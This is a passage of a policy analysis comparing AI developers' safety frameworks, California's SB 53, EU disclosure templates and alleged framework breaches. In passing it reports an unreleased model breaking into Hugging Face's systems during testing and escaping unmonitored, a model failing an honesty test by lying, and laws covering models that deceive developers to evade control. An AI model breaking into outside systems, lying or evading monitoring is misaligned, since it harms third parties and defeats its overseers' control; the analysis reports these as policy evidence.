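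The index is also not fully independent of Stelling and colleagues' study. SaferAI supplied the indicators for the index's section on frameworks and shared the evidence behind its own ratings, although the institute's panel did the grading. Both conclude that thresholds are too vague, but they rely partly on the same evidence.

### Clauses about competitors

Several frameworks tie a developer's safeguards to what other companies do.

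| Developer | Clause |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Might lower its required safeguards if a rival developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Can weigh the extra risk from its model relative to competitors' models |
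| Meta | Sets its highest threshold at models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |

These clauses have some justification. If a dangerous model is already on the market, a second with the same abilities may add little danger. In Anthropic's words, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Stelling and colleagues also cite the Frontier Model Forum, which argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage when its rivals are less strict.

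Such clauses become a problem when many developers have them. Suppose three companies each require safeguards that block 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon, but allow themselves to match a weaker rival. If one drops to 95%, the other two can follow without breaking their own rules, and any further cut would lower the standard again. Stelling and colleagues report that some researchers fear this kind of collective decline, and one reviewer for the Future of Life Institute found the same conditional attitude in "all the developers".

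These clauses also make a framework harder to use as a disclosure. To predict what DeepMind will do, an overseer has to know how capable its rivals' models are, how well those models are protected and how DeepMind judges both. A clause can reduce this problem by requiring the company to announce when it relies on the exception. Anthropic's version 2.2 partly met this standard. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the American government to act. An outsider could check whether Anthropic had made that acknowledgement.

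### Does flexible wording reflect learning?

Developers can defend most of these changes as the result of experience. Microsoft says its qualitative thresholds "offer important flexibility" while people are still working out how to assess the risks. Stelling and colleagues also note the argument that rigid commitments can distort judgement, because a company that has promised to stop at a threshold has a reason to conclude that its model has not reached it.

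OpenAI's framework is the strongest example of change. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds it had imagined there, in text that mostly dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. Another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing.

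But the episode also shows the value of a firm threshold. OpenAI had defined a critical level of cyber capability in advance and required safeguards during development for any model that reached it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused work on Astra when it found that the model might have reached that level. Leaving decisions to the company's discretion worked less well. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what it could do. A company that had promised only to monitor models "as appropriate" could make the same mistake without breaking its promise.

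In response, OpenAI now requires monitoring when its most capable models undergo reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The monitoring samples every token, the small units of text a model processes, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to the computing cost. These details are as checkable as anything in the published frameworks, so a developer's promises don't have to become vaguer with experience.

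The edits by xAI and DeepMind fit the learning argument less well. DeepMind replaced its threshold of a doubling in research speed with "historical rates", which are no easier to measure. If it had found that doubling was the wrong threshold, it could have published a better figure or explained why no figure would work. OpenAI had put a figure on the same danger five months earlier, so it was possible to set one. Merging two cyber thresholds could reflect learning if DeepMind found that the same evidence would trigger both. But scientific uncertainty can't explain why DeepMind stopped naming its councils, or why xAI went from promising to notify law enforcement immediately to saying that it might.

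The disagreement is partly about what frameworks are for. Stelling and colleagues distinguish between a working document that helps a company develop its own methods and a public commitment that outsiders can enforce. Loose wording suits the first purpose, and they conclude that current frameworks are better suited to that purpose than to the second. Some developers have since created a separate document for legal compliance, though OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

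At the end of September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. OpenAI's rewrite of the Preparedness Framework will be a better test of the learning argument than xAI's draft was, because the framework's second version contains figures to compare. Besides the figure for self-improvement, that version defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses (quoted by Stelling and colleagues). If OpenAI changes the figures and explains why, that would suggest it had learned something about the thresholds. If it replaces them with words such as "substantial", readers will no longer be able to check whether it has.

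## What changed when frontier frameworks became mandatory?

Until January 2026, a developer that broke its own safety framework mainly risked bad publicity. Since then, California's attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a second framework to comply with it, and OpenAI published one in May 2026. Both companies also kept their voluntary policies, so readers can compare their legally enforceable promises with voluntary ones that may not be enforceable.

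### What SB 53 requires

California's legislators first tried SB 1047, a frontier AI bill from the 2024 session. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and then convened experts to design a new approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the same pattern across American states, where the strictest proposals for frontier models stalled and more moderate ones became law.

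The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on *large frontier developers*. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework that "describes how" it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of model weights, internal governance and the risks of models used only in-house.

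The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few listed dangers, such as expert help with a weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. The law does not set a capability threshold or specify any safeguards.

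| Document | When the developer owes it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | From 1 January 2026, with a review at least once a year | The public |
| Changed framework, with a justification | Within 30 days of a material change | The public |
| Transparency report on a model | When the developer releases the model, or before | The public |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | California's Office of Emergency Services |
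| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The same office, or another suitable authority in an emergency |

California's public records law does not cover the last two documents. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly incident report, but it will contain only anonymised totals.

The transparency report shows how a large developer applied its framework to a particular model. The developer has to summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to fulfil the framework. If a company has promised a test and the report doesn't mention it, a reader can ask why. Developers may put this information in a *system card*, the technical document that many already publish with a new model.

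SB 53 gives developers discretion over changes to their frameworks. A developer must review its framework every year but need only update it "as appropriate". The law does not define a material change, so the developer initially decides whether an edit needs a public justification. Replacing "will" with "may" in a sentence about outside testing could release the developer from a duty, but its lawyers might call the edit a clarification.

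Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. A redaction shows readers that something is missing. But if a company writes "appropriate thresholds" and never puts a figure in the document, it has redacted nothing, so the redaction rule doesn't require it to explain the omission.

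### The EU, New York and Illinois

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code is more demanding than SB 53 about who is responsible for decisions. Signatories agree to base decisions to develop or release a model on whether its risks are acceptable, and to assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the company, according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). The Code is no firmer than SB 53 about safeguards. Signatories promise mitigations that are "appropriate along the entire model lifecycle", according to the text quoted in the institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025).

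The public may see less of a framework written for the EU than officials do, because signatories give the full text to the EU's AI Office and can publish only a summary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's complete legal framework for California, but for the EU it is only the "publicly available summary" of another document. EU officials may therefore have a more detailed account than California's officials or the public.

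New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish frameworks and follow them, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The article is from the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. The Illinois law is SB 315, and AEI describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, welcomed this as a move toward "a common baseline". A common baseline lets a developer satisfy several governments with one document, which should make frameworks more alike.

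### Why a firm promise became more expensive

Under SB 53, a developer can be penalised for breaking a rule that it wrote itself. Critics infer that the law discourages firm rules:

1. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards.
2. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.
3. Each additional firm promise is one more that the developer can break, and precise promises make a breach easier to prove.
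4. A developer gains no legal protection by promising more than the law requires.
5. A developer that wants to limit its legal risk should therefore promise as little as the law allows, and promise it vaguely.

To illustrate the third premise, suppose a framework contains 10 checkable promises and the company has a 2% chance of accidentally breaking each one in a given year. If the breaches are independent, the company has an 18% chance of breaking at least one. With 40 such promises, the chance is 55%. The company can reduce it to 18% again by changing "will" to "may" in 30 of them, without changing its practices.

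SB 53's list of required subjects keeps developers from leaving a subject out, but it does little to prevent vague answers. For example, a developer must describe how it uses outside assessors, but it can do so in discretionary language. OpenAI writes, "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which covers the subject without committing the company to consult anybody.

The ban on misleading statements covers anything a frontier developer says about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, so it applies to blog posts and voluntary policies as well as the framework the law requires. A company could break the law by advertising a safeguard it doesn't have, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. The ban doesn't require companies to give details, though it makes false ones risky. It also doesn't stop a company from sincerely promising to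 pause and later withdrawing the promise.

A better objection to the critics' argument is that the fines are too small to be a large developer's main reason for avoiding commitments. The imaginary framework with 40 promises would carry an expected penalty of at most $800,000 a year, if each broken promise counted as one violation. When Gallagher wrote, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly nearing $20 billion a year, or $1 million about every 26 minutes. A public finding that a developer broke its safety rules could cost it far more than the fine, for instance if people suing over some other harm used the finding as evidence.

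A developer can also lose much more by keeping a commitment than by breaking it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could have forced the company to slow down while its competitors did not. He doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. This pressure came from the market and existed before SB 53, so the law adds to developers' existing reluctance to admit to such capabilities.

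### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. The company was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In its announcement, Anthropic said the new document would cover SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be.

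The voluntary policy and the compliance framework both sort models by how dangerous their capabilities are, but they differ mainly in what follows when a model reaches a threshold. In its online summary of its commitments, updated in July 2026, Anthropic says that the thresholds in the voluntary policy "map to required security and deployment mitigations", while the compliance framework "assesses" a list of risks and explains the company's approach to reducing them. Gallagher argues that the compliance framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Gallagher's organisation campaigns for stricter rules, but Anthropic's own summary is consistent with this criticism.

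The voluntary policy also gives more detail on how Anthropic makes decisions. Under the policy, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months with its conclusions on whether to continue developing and deploying its models. Outside reviewers examine the reports, which also go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

In December, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". It then removed its commitment to pause unilaterally from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 24 February. Anthropic calls the policy "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks". The company explained the change publicly, but it may have had no legal duty to do so.

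Putting the promise in the compliance framework would have protected it only a little more. SB 53 lets a developer weaken any commitment as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. A company might be able to change a rule, release a model that the old rule would have blocked, and tell the public weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the company had to comply with the published version until it posted the new one, but the statute is unclear on this.

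### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. The company still uses its Preparedness Framework, which it wrote voluntarily.

| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold: the most dangerous level of self-improvement or loss of control | A generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A model "superior to the most expert humans" on most complex projects, which can work alone for long periods and hide attempts to evade control |
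| A required safeguard | Safeguards during development once a model reaches the critical level of cyber capability | "appropriate safety mitigations", and no release while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels |
| Who decides | Sets out the governance of releases in an appendix | Does not name who approves a release, and refers readers to the voluntary framework's appendix |

The legal framework is looser on all three points. It bars OpenAI from releasing a model with unacceptable risk, but OpenAI itself decides how much risk is acceptable. Whether a model has reached a threshold is also partly "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The framework lists no required safeguards for any tier, so an overseer could know which tier a model had reached without knowing what OpenAI was obliged to do about it.

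Other parts of the legal framework are more exacting. It counts a harm as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the voluntary framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Its top tier for cyberattacks is defined concretely, as a model that can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks without human help. The passage on model weights lists encryption, approval by several people, detailed logs and two kinds of outside security audit.

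Many of the specific numbers in OpenAI's framework come from SB 53, including the 50 deaths, the $1 billion, the yearly review and the 30 days for publishing changes. OpenAI repeated the numbers legislators set, but often answered "as appropriate" when they asked only how a company "approaches" a subject. OpenAI is most precise about who makes decisions when it describes changes to the framework itself. It lists the seven kinds of officer or body that may propose an update and the boards that must see a material one.

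OpenAI's legal framework also covers harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference, which is not one of the three areas in its voluntary framework. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no tiers for it. Stelling and colleagues had already found that the voluntary frameworks left specifics for later, and warned that this limits what outsiders can assess before a risk materialises. Anthropic's compliance framework has also widened. Its December announcement didn't list manipulation among the subjects covered, but the July summary did. Both companies' legal frameworks now cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control, probably because both have to satisfy the EU as well as California.

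A company can have innocent reasons to keep a voluntary framework as well as the one the law requires. OpenAI points out that its voluntary framework may define catastrophe differently from the law and doesn't depend on how much computing power a model used. The company also uses that framework to develop its own methods, and might hesitate to experiment in a document it can be penalised for breaching.

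Separating the documents may not fully protect a developer. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and a voluntary policy could fit that description whatever the company calls it. OpenAI has made this easier to argue by writing that its two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices" and by leaving the voluntary one to specify who approves a release.

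Both compliance frameworks are recent, so they started out vague rather than drifting that way. Each company now puts most of its detailed promises in a document it presents as voluntary.

### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers also expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had published and updated fuller texts. It also found that the frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority". This finding covers the five companies together, so it doesn't show which of them lacks what, but it suggests that the mandate has so far added more text than firm commitments. SB 53 also leaves these three gaps open, because a developer can describe its thresholds without numbers,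 its use of outside assessors without an audit, and its governance without naming a decision-maker.

### Alleged breaches

Gallagher describes three cases in which the Midas Project thinks a company broke its published framework. All three concern documents that the companies wrote voluntarily.

| Company | What it had promised | What it allegedly did | Its reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Safeguards against misalignment for any model with "High" cyber capability | Released GPT-5.3-Codex with measures that fell short of the required standard | The wording was "ambiguous" and applied only to models that can also act autonomously over long periods |
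| Google, February 2026 | New evaluations after "a material increase in performance" | Upgraded its Deep Think mode without publishing any | Tests of the underlying model still applied, and further tests had confirmed that it was safe |
| xAI, August 2025 | Not to deploy a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test | Released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% | The model was for coding, so the limit did not apply |

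The case against OpenAI is the most important because it arose under SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported that a violation could expose the company to millions of dollars in fines and become the law's first real test. OpenAI told the magazine that it was "confident in our compliance". The basic facts are largely undisputed. OpenAI said in its safety report on the model that it was activating the safeguards linked to the High rating, but admitted on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

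The remaining dispute is about wording. OpenAI maintains that a model must also be capable of long-range autonomy before the safeguards apply, and says it has no robust way to measure that capability. If so, nobody could have shown that the condition was met. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Critics could find the problem only because OpenAI had published the model's ratings. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) also stated that the model was being treated as High in biology but did not reach that level in AI self-improvement. A company that published only "appropriate safeguards are in place" would have given critics nothing to compare with the framework.

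The evidence against Google is circumstantial. The upgraded Deep Think scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, which looks like a material increase. Google said that Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro and was therefore covered by that model's evaluations. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which may be right, but the release date doesn't prove it.

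xAI's case is the easiest to judge because the company had published a number. Its model scored well over the limit a week after the framework came out, and the framework's readers did not have to interpret anything except whether a coding model was exempt. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. SB 53 was not yet in force when Grok Code Fast 1 came out, so xAI faced no penalty under it. But a cautious lawyer could draw an unhelpful lesson from the three cases: a precise limit left xAI with little to argue, while unclear wording gave OpenAI a defence.

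Gallagher expects the compliance frameworks to produce fewer such disputes because they are easy to satisfy. Anthropic's framework requires so little that an auditor would probably find the company had followed it. A clean record under a framework like that would be weak evidence of safe conduct.

### Enforcement and the level of detail

The Midas Project can publicise an alleged breach, but only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. That allegation doesn't depend on what OpenAI had promised, because an attack can be foreseeable whether or not a company's framework mentions it. If courts accept such claims, a developer will gain less by keeping its framework thin, since it could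 be liable for poor safeguards even if it never promised better ones. A detailed framework might even help it show that it had taken care.

The break-in also shows a limit of the reports that go only to officials. Most of SB 53's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, except in tests designed to elicit that behaviour. A developer might therefore not have to report a model that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anybody. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, mentions models gaining unauthorised access to outside databases and lists better reporting of serious incidents among the things California still has to secure.

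The same report treats "how detailed frontier AI frameworks should be" as a choice California is still making, more than ten months after the law took effect. SB 53 gives state agencies no general power to write rules on what frameworks contain. It penalises a developer that fails to publish a "compliant" document, so the attorney general could press for more detail by treating a very thin framework as non-compliant. A court might disagree, given how little the law requires frameworks to say. Otherwise, the legislature would have to amend the law to require more detail.

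Some experts would not change how much detail the law requires. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised on the report and has since joined OpenAI, says the law's lack of detailed requirements is arguably a strength because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. ARI, an advocacy group, accepts that developers have the deepest expertise but objects that "those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them".

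Developers have asked for more uniform rules. In March 2026, the White House proposed overriding state AI laws without creating a federal duty to publish frameworks, according to Gallagher. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes a blueprint OpenAI published in June for writing the California, New York and Illinois measures into federal law. Anthropic went further on content when it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, saying that developers "should be required to provide greater detail" about their tests and safeguards. This is compatible with publishing a thin compliance framework of its own, because a company that volunteers a firm promise takes on a legal risk that its rivals avoid. If the law required the same detail from all of them, none would be at a disadvantage.

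## Which rules on form and content keep disclosures specific?

A law that required the same detail from every developer would have to define what counts as detail. Comparing two training-data laws that apply to the same companies shows how much the wording matters. California's AB 2013 describes the required summary in open-ended terms, while the EU's AI Act requires developers to fill in a template.

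### One company, two laws

AB 2013 requires a developer to post documentation before each public release or substantial modification of a generative AI system, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*. The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets, but the law does not define that term, according to Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). The law firm Goodwin (2026) observed that many developers had been waiting to see what the leading companies would write and would probably base their own statements on it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named any datasets. When a law leaves the required level of detail undefined, the first vague disclosures can become the standard for other developers.

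The template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) mixes tick boxes with text fields and gives instructions for many of them. The table below compares two OpenAI disclosures. *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in fewer than 300 words, while *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) takes seven pages to cover one model.

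| Subject | California, open wording | EU, template |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | "trillions of tokens" across text, images, audio and video | More than 10 trillion tokens of text, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video |
| Public datasets | None named | Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, with no version given |
| OpenAI's web crawler | Not mentioned | GPTBot, with an account of how it treats paywalls and websites' opt-out signals |
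| Websites crawled | Not mentioned | Categories such as "region-specific portals", with no website named |
| Dates of collection | From about 2018 to the present | Crawling from about March 2013 to May 2026 |
| AI-generated data | Used | Used, and partly made with GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 |
| Copyright | Some data "may be protected by copyright" | Describes opt-outs and the filtering of pirate sites, but not whether the data include protected works |

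The template produced more facts than California's law on almost every subject except copyright. California's law explicitly requires disclosure of whether the data include protected works, which led to at least a hedged admission.

Readers can also check specific answers against each other. OpenAI told Californians that it began collecting data in about 2018, but told Europeans that its crawled data go back to 2013, before the company existed. The explanation may be simple, such as older material that someone else crawled on its behalf. But readers would have no reason to ask for an explanation if both disclosures had said "over several years".

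A good template improves disclosures only from companies that decide to make them, so penalties matter too. Breaking the EU rule can cost a company 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, while the maximum under AB 2013 is $2,500 per violation. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reported in March that the leading developers had published no summaries, although the duty already applied to new models. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and dated its summary 30 July 2026, three days before the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

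### Fixed fields and free text

A fixed field requires every discloser to give the same narrow piece of information, so a writer can't switch to a more comfortable subject. In OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), the long descriptive passages are almost word for word the same as those for GPT-6 Astra, apart from the model's name, so an overseer could skip most of them and lose very little. Nearly all the differences between the two summaries are in fields for a date, a quantity or a name: the latest date of collection, the crawling period, the amount of video and the models that generated synthetic data.

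Even when a field asks a narrow question, writers can still fill it with general prose. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, graded five early documents against 242 criteria. One of them, a data summary for Microsoft's Phi-4, followed the template's structure without claiming to be an official summary. Its answer to a question about whether Microsoft had trained the model on public data was that the company "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which a yes/no box would have prevented.

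Even a tick-box form allows evasive answers if it includes a catch-all option. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report each decision to remove or restrict a user's content to a public database, which opened in September 2023. Platforms choose from set categories, so anyone can count the results. But the original list included "scope of platform service", which could cover almost anything a platform prefers not to host, and a platform can attach the same stock explanation to any number of decisions. People could then search a complete record of decisions without learning why a particular post was removed.

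The AI template's question about commercial licences offers only two answers, "yes" and "no". OpenAI added a third box, "Other (see below)", ticked it, and wrote that it "enters into broad partnerships". It could add the box because it publishes the form as its own PDF. The European Commission has said it aims to provide the template as an online form, which could prevent companies from adding their own options.

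A fixed field needs one clear meaning, or disclosers will choose the easiest reading. The template's most demanding field requires developers to list the top 10% of the domain names they crawled, ranked by the amount of content taken. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no provider had named the websites it crawled. The field's wording partly excuses them. The instructions ask for a list, but the title asks for a "summary", and the accompanying notice says the information should be in "summarised narrative form". Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, warned two weeks after publication that it was also unclear whether the 10% applied to each type of content or to all of it together.

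### One account for each system

Reporting on each AI system separately helps keep disclosures specific, because a statement that has to be true of 20 systems must leave out whatever differs between them. Anthropic and Mistral publish separate EU summaries for models in the same family, and the AI Accountability Lab found that these often show important differences. Google published single documents for whole families, even where it had trained the models in significantly different ways, so readers can't tell which data went into which model.

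Developers can get around a system-level rule by defining the system broadly. The EU allows one summary to cover several models if each model's summary would be identical, and the developer is the first to judge whether that is so. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra also applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so readers can't yet know every model it covers. The rule should require developers to name every model a document covers and add each new one by name.

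Separate accounts for each system also lead to more copied text, as OpenAI's near-identical summaries show. An agency or company could reduce this by describing its general policies once and limiting each system's entry to details specific to that system.

### Required numbers

When a disclosure rule uses a number, the discloser has to make a claim that could turn out to be false, and that claim can have implications the discloser did not spell out. The EU template requires developers to name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data they used of one type, such as images. OpenAI ticked text, images, video and audio, but named only text from Common Crawl. If that answer is complete, no public image dataset exceeded 3%, so OpenAI must have used at least 34 of them, because 33 would add up to at most 99%. The same goes for video and audio. An official could find out with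 one question whether OpenAI did use that many, which would be impossible if the template asked only for "major" datasets.

The template is weaker where it accepts ranges. Its top range for text is anything above 10 trillion tokens, so a developer that moved from 11 trillion to 100 trillion would tick the same box. GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra are both in the top range for text, images and audio, so growth could show only in video, where the reported range did rise.

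Disclosers can also choose a flattering denominator or avoid measuring at all. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard for AI developers, handles missing figures well. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* includes the index's request for the five largest sources of licensed data, its definition of "source" and an example of a good answer: "We license data from only three sources: A, B, and C." OpenAI's entry reads "Not disclosed", which is unhelpful but makes the omission clear.

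### Mandatory topics

Britain's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires large businesses to publish a yearly statement and suggests six subjects the statement "may include", such as checks on suppliers and staff training. A business can comply by stating that it took no steps. Australia's Modern Slavery Act 2018 made a similar list mandatory. Companies must describe their risks, what they did about them and how they assess whether those actions worked. An Australian company that has never assessed its measures therefore has to admit that, invent something or leave a visible gap, whereas a British one can omit the subject.

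AI disclosures suggest that it matters whether an item is required or optional. In the Australian transparency statements that Pan and colleagues studied, agencies covered each required subject much more often than the optional definition of AI. The EU template ends most of its sections with an optional box, and OpenAI wrote "N/A" in seven of the ten optional boxes in its GPT-6 Astra summary.

Requiring a topic guarantees only that companies will mention it. Any company could address the Australian criterion on effectiveness by writing "We review our policies each year to make sure they are effective". Long lists of topics can also lead to padding, because a company with nothing to report on a topic still has to write something, as low-risk American companies did when risk sections became compulsory. Letting such companies tick "does not apply" and give a reason would avoid this.

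### A separate place for generic risks

Since November 2020, the SEC has required American companies to put risks that could apply to any company at the end of the risk section, under the heading "General Risk Factors". Investors can then skip these risks, and can see when they make up most of a company's list. A risk section longer than 15 pages also needs a summary of no more than two pages.

However, the company decides which risks are generic. A bank can move "AI may expose us to new regulation" into the main section by changing it to "our use of AI in lending may expose us to new regulation", which any other bank could also print. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found boilerplate about AI in filings for 2024, four years after the rule took effect, so the rule did not eliminate generic text. They did not record which heading the boilerplate appeared under, so their result doesn't show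 whether the rule made it easier for readers to avoid.

A regulator, rather than companies, could decide what counts as generic by writing the generic passages itself, much like the baseline risks the SEC's chair has suggested. Companies could then refer to a standard paragraph on AI regulation, for instance, in a single line.

### Change logs and update dates

A change log helps readers find what changed. Cohen and colleagues found that investors handled changes in annual reports better when the text pointed them out. Without a log, readers have to work out the changes themselves, as with the unexplained revisions to xAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks. SB 53's duty to justify material changes comes close to requiring a log. For tracking changes, the EU template includes only a version number and links to earlier versions.

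Developers can avoid even that modest record without breaking a rule. OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra are both labelled "v1" because each new model gets a new document. A comparison between models would be more revealing, but neither document includes one. *GPT-5.5* (2026), AI Accountability Lab's evaluation of another OpenAI summary, also noted that the summary did not indicate changes or link to other versions. A better rule would require each developer to list the differences from its previous comparable model, quoting the old and new wording.

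Calendar and event-based deadlines fail in different ways. A yearly deadline prompts an organisation to review its text, but also makes it easy to change the date and reprint the rest. An event-based deadline produces an update when there is something to report, as with the American quarterly reports in which new risk factors moved share prices, but the organisation decides whether an event was important enough to count. The EU combines the two for developers that keep training a model on new data. They must update the summary every six months if its content needs to change, or sooner if the change is "materially significant".

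The trigger for a disclosure works best when outsiders can see it, like a model's release. OpenAI dated the GPT-6 Astra summary one day before the model reached the EU market. "Materially significant" training also triggers an update, but it happens inside the company, so an overseer would not know that the update was due.

### A central archive

AB 2013 and the AI Act both let developers publish on their own websites, and neither creates a central collection. Blankvoort and colleagues had to use search engines, chatbots and manual checks of developers' legal pages to find their five documents. Far more documents existed by August 2026, but the AI Accountability Lab still found Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's pages almost by accident. The lab has since become the unofficial archive. By early December, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that the lab thought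 were missing one.

An official archive that kept every version would let researchers measure drift and would make missing documents obvious. Australia has a government register of modern slavery statements. The EU's moderation database is also centralised, but its catch-all category shows that collecting disclosures in one place doesn't prevent empty answers. An archive also makes copying easier, because drafters can quickly find a respected organisation's statement, so it should let readers search for shared passages.

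### What better questions cannot fix

In January 2026, Shen and colleagues described three fallacies behind laws on AI data transparency, each a gap between what a disclosure law is meant to achieve and what it does achieve.

They call the first one the *specification gap*. Lawmakers announce a goal, then require information that could never achieve it. For example, if a novelist wants to know whether a developer trained on her book, even an excellent list of data sources may not tell her. She needs to ask about that title and get a yes or no, which Shen and colleagues call membership access. The EU has taken a small step toward this by recommending that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular website, but compliance is voluntary.

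The *enforcement gap* appears when nobody checks the answers. Nutrition labels, to which campaigners often compare AI disclosures, have a poor record in America. In random samples in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency and the Department of Agriculture later gave up random sampling. AI disclosures are harder to check than food labels because outsiders usually can't tell from a finished model what went into it.

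Finally, even accurate disclosures may change nothing, a problem called the *impact gap*. If every model that writes good news articles was trained on copyrighted journalism, a customer who objects has no comparable model to switch to.

The impact gap also covers answers that comply with the rules but evade their purpose. A company can list thousands of data sources without saying which were important, or write "publicly available online content" without naming any. To prevent this, the rules should require companies to name their sources and rank them by size. A company can also relabel or reprocess a dataset instead of using less sensitive data. The EU template forbids one version of this, in which developers split a dataset to get below the 3% threshold.

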